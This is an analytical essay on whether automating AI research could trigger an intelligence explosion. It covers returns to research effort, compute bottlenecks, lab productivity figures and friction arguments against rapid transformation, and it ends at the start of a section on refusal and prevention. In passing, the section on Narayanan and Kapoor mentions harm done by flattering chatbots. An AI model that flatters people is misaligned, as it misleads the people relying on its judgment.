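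*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that are trying to automate AI research. The paper focuses on software, meaning the algorithms, data and code that turn computing power into a capable system. A laboratory can use better software for further research almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

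Chan and colleagues estimate how large an automated workforce could be by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million automated researchers, an estimate that could be ten times too high or too low. Frontier companies currently employ thousands of human researchers.

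The estimate assumes that a system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that more advanced systems might need much more computing. But even a hundredfold rise in running costs would leave the equivalent of 200,000 researchers.

### The returns to research effort

A larger workforce speeds research up once. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort that goes into improving it. Chan and colleagues use the equation from Charles Jones that Kremer fitted to world population, with different symbols:

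dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster software improves when effort rises. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. It is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

(1/A)·dA/dt = E^λ ÷ A^β

With a constant research staff and β equal to 1, doubling the quality of the software halves its growth rate.

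Software grows at a constant rate if E^λ rises as fast as A^β. Software then doubles λ/β times for every doubling of effort. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort, which researchers can estimate from historical data. For example, if effort doubled every two years while software doubled every year, r would be 2.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research. Software that needs half as much computing lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same machines, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. If r is below 1, each improvement still helps to find the next, but the next takes longer.

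In the calculated examples below, β is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes six months.

| Doubling of software quality | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.2 months | 6 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Fourth | 2.1 months | 6 months | 17 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 6 months | 24 months |
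| Time for ten doublings | 20 months | 5 years | 37 years |

When r is 1.5, growth is hyperbolic and the formula reaches infinity soon after the tenth doubling. Progress slows down when r is 0.5, even though AI systems do all the research, so full automation alone is not enough to cause an explosion.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly it accelerates. If λ were 0.15 and β 0.1, r would also be 1.5, but each doubling would still take 97% as long as the last.

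The claim that better software adds researchers is easiest to defend when the improvement lets AI systems run on less computing power. Much of the progress in AI has instead reduced the computing power needed to train systems, which lets a laboratory build a more capable system with the same computers. Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one much better researcher is worth, so Chan and colleagues have to assume that a more capable system adds to the effective number of researchers in the same proportion, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

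### Estimates of r for AI

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three fields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an article for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They compared growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort, which they measured by counting published papers. Their central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models, where the 90% interval was 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) were wide enough to include values well below 1.

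Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how quickly progress could speed up. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

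The same formula reaches infinity about two months later, which Chan and colleagues regard as impossible because computers can run only so fast and researchers have to solve some problems in sequence. They also say that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. A tenfold speed-up on this path takes about eight and a half doublings, so it requires software about 360 times as good as today's. The starting value of r does not determine whether software can improve that much.

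"Ten times as fast" also refers only to software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which simulates the same process, attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to increased computing. If computing stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast as before to keep overall progress steady, so a tenfold speed-up in software would mean about a fivefold speed-up overall.

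The historical data may make r look too high, because computing grew quickly throughout the period and some of the gains that researchers credit to software may have been possible only with larger computers. But most estimates ignore improvements made after the main training run, such as better ways for a model to use tools, which makes r look too low.

A count of papers on language leaves out relevant work from other fields. For example, many language models use residual connections, which pass information past some of a network's layers and were inspired by computer vision researchers. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Its computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. They gave computing two thirds of the weight because it accounted for about that share of research spending.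 These figures give an r of about 0.96, on the other side of the threshold, although this method leaves out academic research.

Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the equation would hold in an explosion. Economists built it for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, but an explosion would increase research effort by orders of magnitude. They argue that even with unlimited copies of the best human researcher, a laboratory couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes, because it would have to wait for experiments to finish.

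### Computing power for experiments

Waiting for experiments matters because AI researchers need computers as well as ideas. In a software-driven explosion, the number of AI researchers multiplies while the computers stay the same. In Ho and Whitfill's simple version of the problem, computing accounts for two thirds of what research effort achieves and thinking for one third, so multiplying the thinkers alone has only a third of the effect. All their central estimates of r then fall below 1. With Chan and colleagues' average values, this change would make each doubling take about 46% longer than the last, instead of 24% less time.

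Whether the feedback loop causes an explosion depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing by choosing and designing their experiments more carefully, and the condition for an explosion is still that r exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, scarce computing eventually limits progress however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improved, so that progress would accelerate even with a constant human staff, and hardly anyone believes this is the case.

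Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of four laboratories: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They collected salaries, staff numbers and computing prices from 2014 to 2024. If a laboratory buys much more computing per employee when computing becomes cheaper relative to salaries, then computing and employees are good substitutes.

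The first specification treats research as a combination of researchers' work and raw computing power. The estimate of σ was 2.58, meaning that when salaries rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, laboratories used about 2.6% more computing per employee. On this estimate, a growing population of AI researchers could manage with the existing computers.

The second specification assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest current training runs, and it gives an estimate of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in economic theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would produce no extra progress.

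The two results differ because the price of raw computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Laboratories spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. Given the falling price of raw computing, this suggests that they were willing to use it in place of people. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that an experiment of that size became more expensive, even relative to salaries. Given that rising price, the growing share suggests that laboratories couldn't replace large experiments with more people.

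The data aren't enough to determine which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one for each company and year, and no record of how much computing went to research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. They acknowledge that this treats the number of frontier-sized experiments as constant, which is the quantity the second specification is about. The assumption also puts nearly the same number on both sides of the equation, which can by itself push the estimate towards zero. The first specification has a problem too, because if it were right, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer.

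The assumed ratio may also be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and other work. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect Whitfill and Wu's results, but a ratio that changed over the years would.

Better researchers might also learn more from small experiments. AI developers already predict how large models will perform by training much smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu show that this ability affects whether an explosion occurs only if it keeps improving as models grow, since a fixed ability multiplies the number of useful experiments only once. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly produce that continued improvement, but nobody has shown that it would.

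A bottleneck also doesn't rule out a large temporary speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought considers a case in which σ is about 0.83, so computing eventually limits research. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress about 30-fold (with equal weight on computing and thinking, the formula gives 2^5, or 32). That exceeds the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculated, though the acceleration wouldn't sustain itself.

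Limited computing could also slow progress because many of the best algorithms help large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a system's capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't raise capability until the laboratory gets more computers. They add that developers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they were building large models. If computing stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for other kinds.

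### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

In 1998 Hanson objected that anyone improving a mind will make the easy improvements first. Each generation would be smarter than the last but would face a harder problem, so greater intelligence needn't bring faster progress. The equation for r already includes this effect through β, and the objection holds if β is larger than λ.

The best evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found falling research productivity in fields from computer chips to farming and medicine. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

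Research productivity can fall even when r is above 1. Research effort in the chip industry grew by nearly 7% a year while chip density grew by about 35%, which gives an r of about 5. There was no explosion because the chips didn't do the research, and companies had to hire every additional researcher. For the American economy as a whole, the estimates of Bloom and colleagues imply an r of only about a third. These values aren't directly comparable with those for AI because, as Chan and colleagues note, Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which includes equipment as well as labour and makes r look higher. But the values range from a third to 5, so the value for AI can't be inferred from the history of other technologies.

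In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that Chalmers gives too little support for the claim that intelligence would keep growing in proportion. Chalmers had pointed out that a fairly small difference in ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this shows at most that one increase in ability can have large effects. An explosion needs such increases to continue over many generations of machines, even as good ideas become scarce and other limits appear. He is right that examples of genius can't establish this. An estimate of r is better evidence because it includes the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but it too covers only the levels of software that researchers have already reached.

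Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. This is a weaker objection, because whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are a kind of logarithmic scale, on which each extra point multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. The feedback loop depends on how much research a more capable system can do, and Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of the loop is the same whichever scale is used to measure capability.

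In *The Slowdown Hypothesis* (2012), the philosophers Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti accept that human-like AI is possible but argue that the recent history of AI and neuroscience points away from a singularity. They claim that progress slows as researchers approach human-like intelligence. Yudkowsky, who wrote the reply published with their chapter, has argued elsewhere that human evolution is evidence against steeply diminishing returns, since later increases in our ancestors' intelligence did not take vastly longer than earlier ones. He adds that people have never been able to use the profits of science to enlarge or speed up their own brains, as an AI system could. Evolution and engineering are very different processes, so the evolutionary record is only loose evidence about r. AI has also advanced quickly since 2012, which counts against the slowdown that Plebe and Perconti described.

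AI systems might speed up some parts of research and leave others unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model that depends on two processes, where the total compute needed is the sum of what each uses. If each uses half and AI makes one ten times as efficient, the whole becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Even infinite improvement in that process would at most double overall efficiency. Progress would come in a spurt and then stall until AI could also improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result, such as in making existing code run faster.

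In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy in which AI fully automates software research and 5% of research in other sectors. Improvements in each sector help the others, and higher output pays for more research. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks from tasks not yet automated don't change this result if automation spreads to those tasks fast enough. That condition matters because researchers have little evidence about which tasks will remain hard to automate.

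Training also takes time. The longest runs can now take three months or more, but in Chan and colleagues' calculation the third doubling of software quality would take only about 2.6 months. To keep that pace, laboratories would need to shorten their runs or keep improving the same model after its main training. More efficient training would help shorten runs, but no one knows how far either method can go.

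Data may limit progress more in some fields than in others. Text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can instead generate their own attempts and learn from those that succeed. AI research suits this method because an AI system can make a change and quickly test whether it helped. In biology, a test may require a slow and expensive experiment. AI research could therefore accelerate well before most other kinds of work.

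Genewein and colleagues expect such limits to eventually turn any hyperbolic growth into an S-curve, but they don't know when the limits would start to slow growth. If that happened only after software had become hundreds of times better, the intelligence explosion would already have happened.

### What laboratories have measured so far

Laboratories have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI systems do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how staff went from writing all the code themselves, to copying short passages from chatbots, to using agents that can write entire files. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI systems did with only broad human supervision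 rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

These shares are weak evidence about the speed of research. If writing code took 30% of a researcher's time, a machine that did it instantly would make the researcher about 1.4 times as productive, because the other tasks would take as long as before. A company may also accept code that it wouldn't previously have paid anyone to write.

Cunningham and colleagues collected more direct measures. In a survey by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain from using Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's models. Such self-reports are hard to trust, because in an earlier METR experiment, experienced programmers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools but thought they had worked faster.

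Anthropic tested research judgment by comparing its models with its researchers on choosing the next step in a project. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. But Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days, and Anthropic reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

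Cunningham and colleagues have made the first attempt to compare such figures with the strength the loop would need. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that AI systems can speed up without any growth in human labour, computing or other outside inputs. It occurs if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- the returns to research effort, r
- the increase in research effort from a more capable AI system
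- the increase in capability from more efficient software

They take r to be about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Multiplying software efficiency by about 2.7 raises the score by about 6.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each additional point increases research effort by at least about 15% (1/6.5).

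To estimate the actual increase, they compared two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI made engineers more productive at all. If productivity has since risen fourfold, it rose about 9% for each point. To reach the threshold, it would have had to rise about twelvefold over the same 16 points.

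The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it applies to staff, who are only one input to research. For both reasons, the loop is further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over the period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

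The threshold is also uncertain, partly because estimates of how fast software efficiency grows differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold growth a year but cite another estimate of tenfold. If efficiency grew tenfold and research effort still grew threefold, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of the actual gain. This could reverse the conclusion even if the AI systems were no more useful. If research effort has recently grown faster than threefold, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests it might have, r would be smaller and the threshold higher.

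In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of its authors conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because the evidence for each possible bottleneck is not overwhelming. They ask laboratories to publish more data. For example, they need the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems as researchers, which no laboratory has published.

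## The case that economic and social friction would slow progress

The equation for r describes a laboratory that needs only computers and researchers. Real laboratories also need customers, suppliers, electricity and permission, and their inventions change little until other people use them. Writers who expect friction (anything economic, organisational, cultural, legal or physical that slows invention or adoption) think these needs would keep an acceleration from becoming an explosion. Most of them accept that machines will become more intelligent than people, but doubt that the rest of the world could keep pace with them.

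### Benford's resistive term

In 1998 Robin Hanson gathered comments on Vinge's singularity from about a dozen scientists and writers. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and that such a term always exists. For example, an equation for a falling body predicts ever higher speed unless it includes air resistance, which makes the speed level off. Benford meant that nothing in society works perfectly. A small group that raced ahead would suffer breakdowns and power failures, and would still need supplies and protection from the people it had left behind, some of them envious. He expected most of humanity to take no part.

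Whether drag prevents an explosion depends on how steeply it rises as the quantity grows. A quantity X that starts at 1 and grows at the rate dX/dt = X²/4 reaches infinity after four years. Subtracting a drag of 0.1X from that rate cancels 40% of the initial growth, but X still reaches infinity after 5.1 years because the drag rises in proportion to X while the growth rises with X². Subtracting X³/400 instead cancels only 1% of the initial growth, but X levels off at 100 because this drag rises faster than the growth.

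Benford is right that something will keep the quantity finite, but X still passes 90 after 4.2 years in the second case. Friction that is barely noticeable now but rises steeply as technology advances may also matter more than friction that looks heavy today.

Other participants named specific causes of delay. Anders Sandberg pointed out that knowledge becomes more specialised as it grows, so a project needs experts from more fields. He estimated that a group would have to be somewhere between the size of a small nation and the entire world economy to keep advancing indefinitely on its own. A laboratory running millions of AI researchers might have enough specialists without hiring anyone, though it would still depend on other people's factories. Alexander Chislenko expected automatic design methods to be slow wherever mistakes are dangerous, as in the control software of a nuclear power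 station, a concern that applies however many researchers there are.

### More's surge

Max More accepted that someone would build human-level AI but saw no reason why superintelligence should quickly follow. He wrote that human-level minds already exist in large numbers, and that the cognitive scientists among them have not yet made anything smarter. He argued that a faster human-level mind would still have the same limited imagination and the same trouble with long chains of reasoning, and would still have to wait for experiments and slower colleagues. A few such minds would make little difference to the world. Millions of them working together would bring swift improvement, but More did not expect a sharp break.

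He was even more doubtful that a superintelligence, once it existed, would transform the world within days or weeks. It would need plenty of money and other people's cooperation, so it would mostly have to work at the pace of existing organisations. As it became part of the economy, it would speed everything up somewhat. As evidence, More pointed to business computers. Companies used them for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with great gains in intelligence taking years, decades or even centuries.

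More's comparison with human scientists is weaker now than it was in 1998, because the automated workforce that Chan and colleagues describe would number in the millions and could work on a single problem. His point about waiting has held up better. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study published by Forethought, focuses on the generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. Growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

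In the original version of the speed explosion, successive doublings of computer speed take 24 months, 12, 6 and so on. Suppose each doubling also needs three months of experiments, construction or negotiation that faster thinking can't shorten. The doublings then take 27 months, 15, 9, 6, 4.5 and so on, but never less than three. Ten doublings take about six and a half years, and speed never becomes infinite. But by the end it is growing almost sixteenfold a year, which most people would still call an explosion. If the wait were three years instead of three months, ten doublings would take 34 years, and More's word "surge" would fit better. His argument therefore depends on how long the waits are, and he gave no estimate.

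### More ideas than anyone can use

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) continued the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to improve the human condition through technology. Hal Finney, a software developer, suggested that the large stock of installed technology and natural human conservatism might create a new kind of economy, in which ideas leave the laboratories far faster than society can absorb them. He imagined a "social shear", in which some people push forward, others hang back, and still others try to hold society together. Economic growth might then be a poor measure of progress.

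On the same day, Hanson replied that growth had worked this way for a long time. There have always been many more ideas than people could carry out, and how fast people can absorb change has long been one limit on growth.

His answer weakens one form of the friction argument and strengthens another. Past growth rates already include the effects of habit, old equipment and slow institutions, so these are not reasons to expect growth below the historical trend. But if growth has always been limited by how fast people can absorb new ideas, a large increase in ideas from AI would raise growth by much less than one would expect from their number, unless AI also helped people absorb them.

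### Kurzweil's stones in a stream

In a 2002 dialogue with Kurzweil, More found Kurzweil's curves persuasive as a description of invention, at least where computing drives it, but less persuasive about what happens afterwards. Steel mills, electricity and the telephone each took decades to have widespread effects. Fuel cells had been invented long before the dialogue but were only then becoming useful. In his work with businesses, More had seen companies buy powerful customer-relations software and fail with it because they kept their old procedures and still rewarded staff for the old behaviour. He also thought that programming tools improved slowly, and that the slower parts of technology and society would hold back the faster ones.

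More could not model these sources of friction formally. He thought they might delay the transition by a couple of years, or perhaps by twenty. He also expected them to ease late in the process, once people understood emotions and social processes well enough to change them. Practice would then catch up with technology, so Kurzweil's formulas might overstate early progress and understate progress in the last stages. If More is right, even several decades of slow adoption would not show that adoption will stay slow.

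Kurzweil replied that progress flows around cultural and religious resistance like water around stones in a stream. His example was the controversy over stem cells. He opposed a ban on therapeutic cloning but thought the dispute had pushed scientists towards converting one type of cell directly into another, which he considered a better method. Later work supports the example, since Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into stem cells in 2006. Kurzweil added that people were adopting new technologies faster and faster, and that organisations unable to change would lose out to others. He also argued that people who keep using old technology do not appreciably slow those developing new technology, giving the example of farmers who still plough with oxen while Intel designs chips.

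A slow part of society can hold back a fast part if it provides something the fast part needs and can't get elsewhere. The farmer with the oxen doesn't delay Intel, because he supplies nothing it needs, but a power company that takes five years to connect a new factory could, as could a government that refuses a permit. Stem-cell researchers had another route available, but Kurzweil gave no reason to think that there will always be one.

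More and Kurzweil ended with similar views. More's best guess for the singularity was the middle of the century, with a range from 2020 to 2100, while Kurzweil's was 2045. More agreed that resistance would probably derail progress only locally and temporarily, but insisted that this could still kill people, such as patients whose treatment arrives too late.

More returned to the subject in June 2025 with *Putting Brakes on the Singularity*, which mostly repeats his 1998 reasoning about what slows progress. Companies have to fit new technology into existing equipment and business models, as they did with electric power and personal computers. They also have to change incentives, since a shared customer database works only if salespeople trust their colleagues enough to give up leads. Regulations differ from country to country, and people avoid systems they distrust. He still doubted that faster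 processing would by itself solve harder problems. He objected to the speed that others predicted, but didn't call for anyone to stop developing AI.

In August 2025, More published a sequel, *The Non-Singular Singularity*. A reader commented that American productivity had grown by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% over the next 35 years, the opposite of what one would expect on the way to a singularity. A reply, apparently from More, agreed that there was no sign yet of faster economic growth, but added that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend rather than a smooth exponential. The productivity figures therefore count against claims that the acceleration is already visible, but they are little evidence against a later break.

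### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the friction case much further in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They think it may transform society, but over decades and with people in control. They distinguish four stages, each with its own speed limits: the invention of new methods, such as language models; the development of useful products; a person's or firm's decision to use them; and the wider social process through which use spreads.

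Safety is one of these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old, partly because more complex models are harder to test. A tool that Epic, an American medical records company, built to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows the danger. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was drawing on the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

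How quickly organisations adapt also limits progress. Electric power brought factories little benefit for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Large gains came when owners redesigned their buildings around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Firms across many industries had to find the right arrangement by experiment.

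The need to learn from the real world slows the development of products too. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets a car drive in more places and collect better data. That loop has taken more than two decades, because companies could expand only as far as safety allowed in each round. In many other kinds of work, the knowledge an AI system would need is unwritten or private, and each organisation may have to teach it to the system separately. Where progress requires experiments on people, as with drugs or economic policy, society limits how fast anyone can learn.

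Narayanan and Kapoor say that this argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen inside a laboratory without contradicting their main claim, that it would not quickly transform the economy. They also have separate doubts about the explosion itself. Researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, as they have around the transformer, the design behind most language models, and one large study of citations found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. AI development also already relies heavily on AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. They develop these doubts less than their argument about adoption, and they don't estimate how much AI systems speed up research.

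### Do cautious or bold users set the pace?

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, replies to the essay point by point in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects a self-improvement loop within two to ten years. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most conservative users, although the boldest ones determine how fast a technology spreads. There is still no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but many doctors type their treatment plans into ChatGPT and ask whether they have missed anything, which they can do without a hospital committee approving a purchase. A system that converses like a colleague fits into existing work far more easily than a specialised statistical model.

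This is good evidence that individuals can start using AI quickly, but weaker evidence that institutions can. A doctor who consults a chatbot is like a factory owner who replaces a steam engine with an electric motor without rearranging the machines. The change is quick and probably useful, but the larger gains depend on reorganising the hospital, which the doctor can't do alone.

The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades spent on self-driving cars must reflect how much data current systems need. Better systems might need much less. This is a fair objection to treating the slow pace as fixed, but learning to drive is only part of the delay. Someone would still have to show that a fleet was safe, however quickly it had learned. Regulators and insurers already know roughly how dangerous new human drivers are, and one driver's bad habit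 affects only one car, while a fault in shared software can affect an entire fleet.

The deeper disagreement is about who has to adopt AI for it to matter. The AI Futures Project bases its forecast mainly on adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories can use a new model as soon as it works. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and armies face different pressures. Even if their examples from hospitals, courts and factories are typical of the economy, they might reveal little about these three groups.

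Other critics question the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan describes a fairly near future where chief executives could hand most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. The post questions whether machines that can think so much like people are normal. The friction described in the essay comes largely from how slowly people reorganise their work, and a company that let an AI system make its decisions might reorganise much faster. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, which may be right but is not evidence about how quickly organisations such as hospitals change.

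In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, the belief that a technology's own logic fixes its social effects. They think social effects are harder to predict than technical capabilities. They note that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened. This is a reason to allow for obstacles that nobody has identified yet, though unforeseen social effects could just as well speed up adoption.

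### Why people put off upgrading

Slow adoption can be rational. A person who switches to a new version of a tool has to relearn it, and may find that it doesn't work with old files or colleagues' software. They also have to discover the new version's faults, having already learned to avoid the old one's. These losses of money, time and reliability are called the switching cost.

Rapid progress gives people another reason to wait before adopting a new version, since a better one may arrive soon. The better the next version is expected to be, the stronger this reason is. Suppose a new version would add 0.1 a year to the value of someone's work, another due in six months would add 0.2 a year instead, and each change costs 0.08. Over two years, a person who adopts only the first version gains 0.12 after costs, a person who adopts both gains 0.19, and a person who waits for the second gains 0.22.

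A simple model extends this reasoning to a steady stream of new versions. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let the work someone does with today's best version be worth 1 a year, and let the frontier improve by a constant amount a each year. Every upgrade brings the user up to the frontier and costs C, in the same units. If the user upgrades every T years, switching costs C/T a year. Between upgrades the gap in quality grows from zero to aT, so on average the user loses aT/2. The total annual loss is

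C/T + aT/2

Upgrading more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

T = √(2C/a)

If C is 0.08, about a month's work, and the frontier improves by 0.10 a year, the best interval is √1.6, or 1.26 years. The table shows what happens when progress is four times and then sixteen times as fast.

| Improvement per year (a) | Best interval between upgrades | Average time behind the frontier | Largest gap in quality |
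|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.26 years | 0.63 years | 0.13 |
| 0.40 | 0.63 years | 0.32 years | 0.25 |
| 1.60 | 0.32 years | 0.16 years | 0.51 |

Each time the pace of progress quadruples, users upgrade twice as often, so their tools lag the frontier by half as many months. But because the frontier is moving four times as fast, the gap in quality doubles. Friction would therefore seem to be disappearing if measured by months of delay, but getting worse if measured by the gap between ordinary users' tools and the best available.

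In this model, friction delays the benefits of progress. Users catch up at every upgrade, so over many years their tools improve at the same average rate as the frontier. A larger C lengthens the delay but doesn't change that rate.

The result depends on people's willingness to change more and more often. If they refuse to upgrade more than once every two years, however good the new versions are, the largest gap at the fastest pace in the table is 3.2 instead of 0.51. The delay no longer shrinks as progress accelerates, so the gap grows in proportion to the pace. Growth still continues under this limit as long as each upgrade takes people all the way to the frontier. But if they can also absorb only a limited amount of change with each upgrade, their progress has a fixed maximum rate, whatever the laboratories achieve, and Finney's social shear would keep widening.

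A capable AI could also lower the switching cost by converting the old files, testing the new version and teaching people only what had changed. If C fell to 0.02 while a rose to 0.40, people would upgrade about every four months and the largest gap would return to 0.13. The AI Futures Project observes that a conversational system fits easily into existing work, which implies that C is already low. That is more plausible for a single user than for a bank that must prove to its regulator that the new system makes no new kinds of mistake.

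### Ford's argument about demand

In *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), software entrepreneur Martin Ford argued that rapid adoption of automation could itself slow technological progress. He expected most routine jobs to be automated before a singularity, because automating them should take less advanced technology. Unemployed workers would have little to spend, so consumer demand would collapse and companies would have less reason to invest in better technology. Development might then stall before machines became intelligent enough to improve themselves.

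Suppose wages make up 60 of every 100 units of an economy's income, and machines come to do a third of paid work. The 20 units that workers earned for that work then go to the machines' owners. If workers spent 95% of this income and owners spend 50%, consumer spending falls by 9 units. That would cause a severe recession unless something else made up for the lost spending.

Several things could sustain demand if automation put many people out of work. Governments could tax company owners and support the unemployed. The owners might invest what they don't spend, including in computers for AI. Companies can also sell to governments, armed forces, other companies and the rich. Investors usually do expect someone to buy the final product, so Ford's worry is reasonable for an economy that relies on mass consumption and doesn't redistribute income. It is less convincing as a reason why research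 would stop.

Ford's order of events is also uncertain. Laboratories may automate much of their own work before other employers automate most routine jobs, so the self-improvement loop could start while most people still have wages to spend. Ford's argument also conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's. If organisations take decades to adopt AI, mass unemployment won't arrive suddenly.

### Refusal and prevention

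Chalmers used the term "defeaters" for things, whether deliberate or accidental, that could stop capable systems from building more intelligent ones. He distinguished them from obstacles in the structure of intelligence itself, such as diminishing returns.

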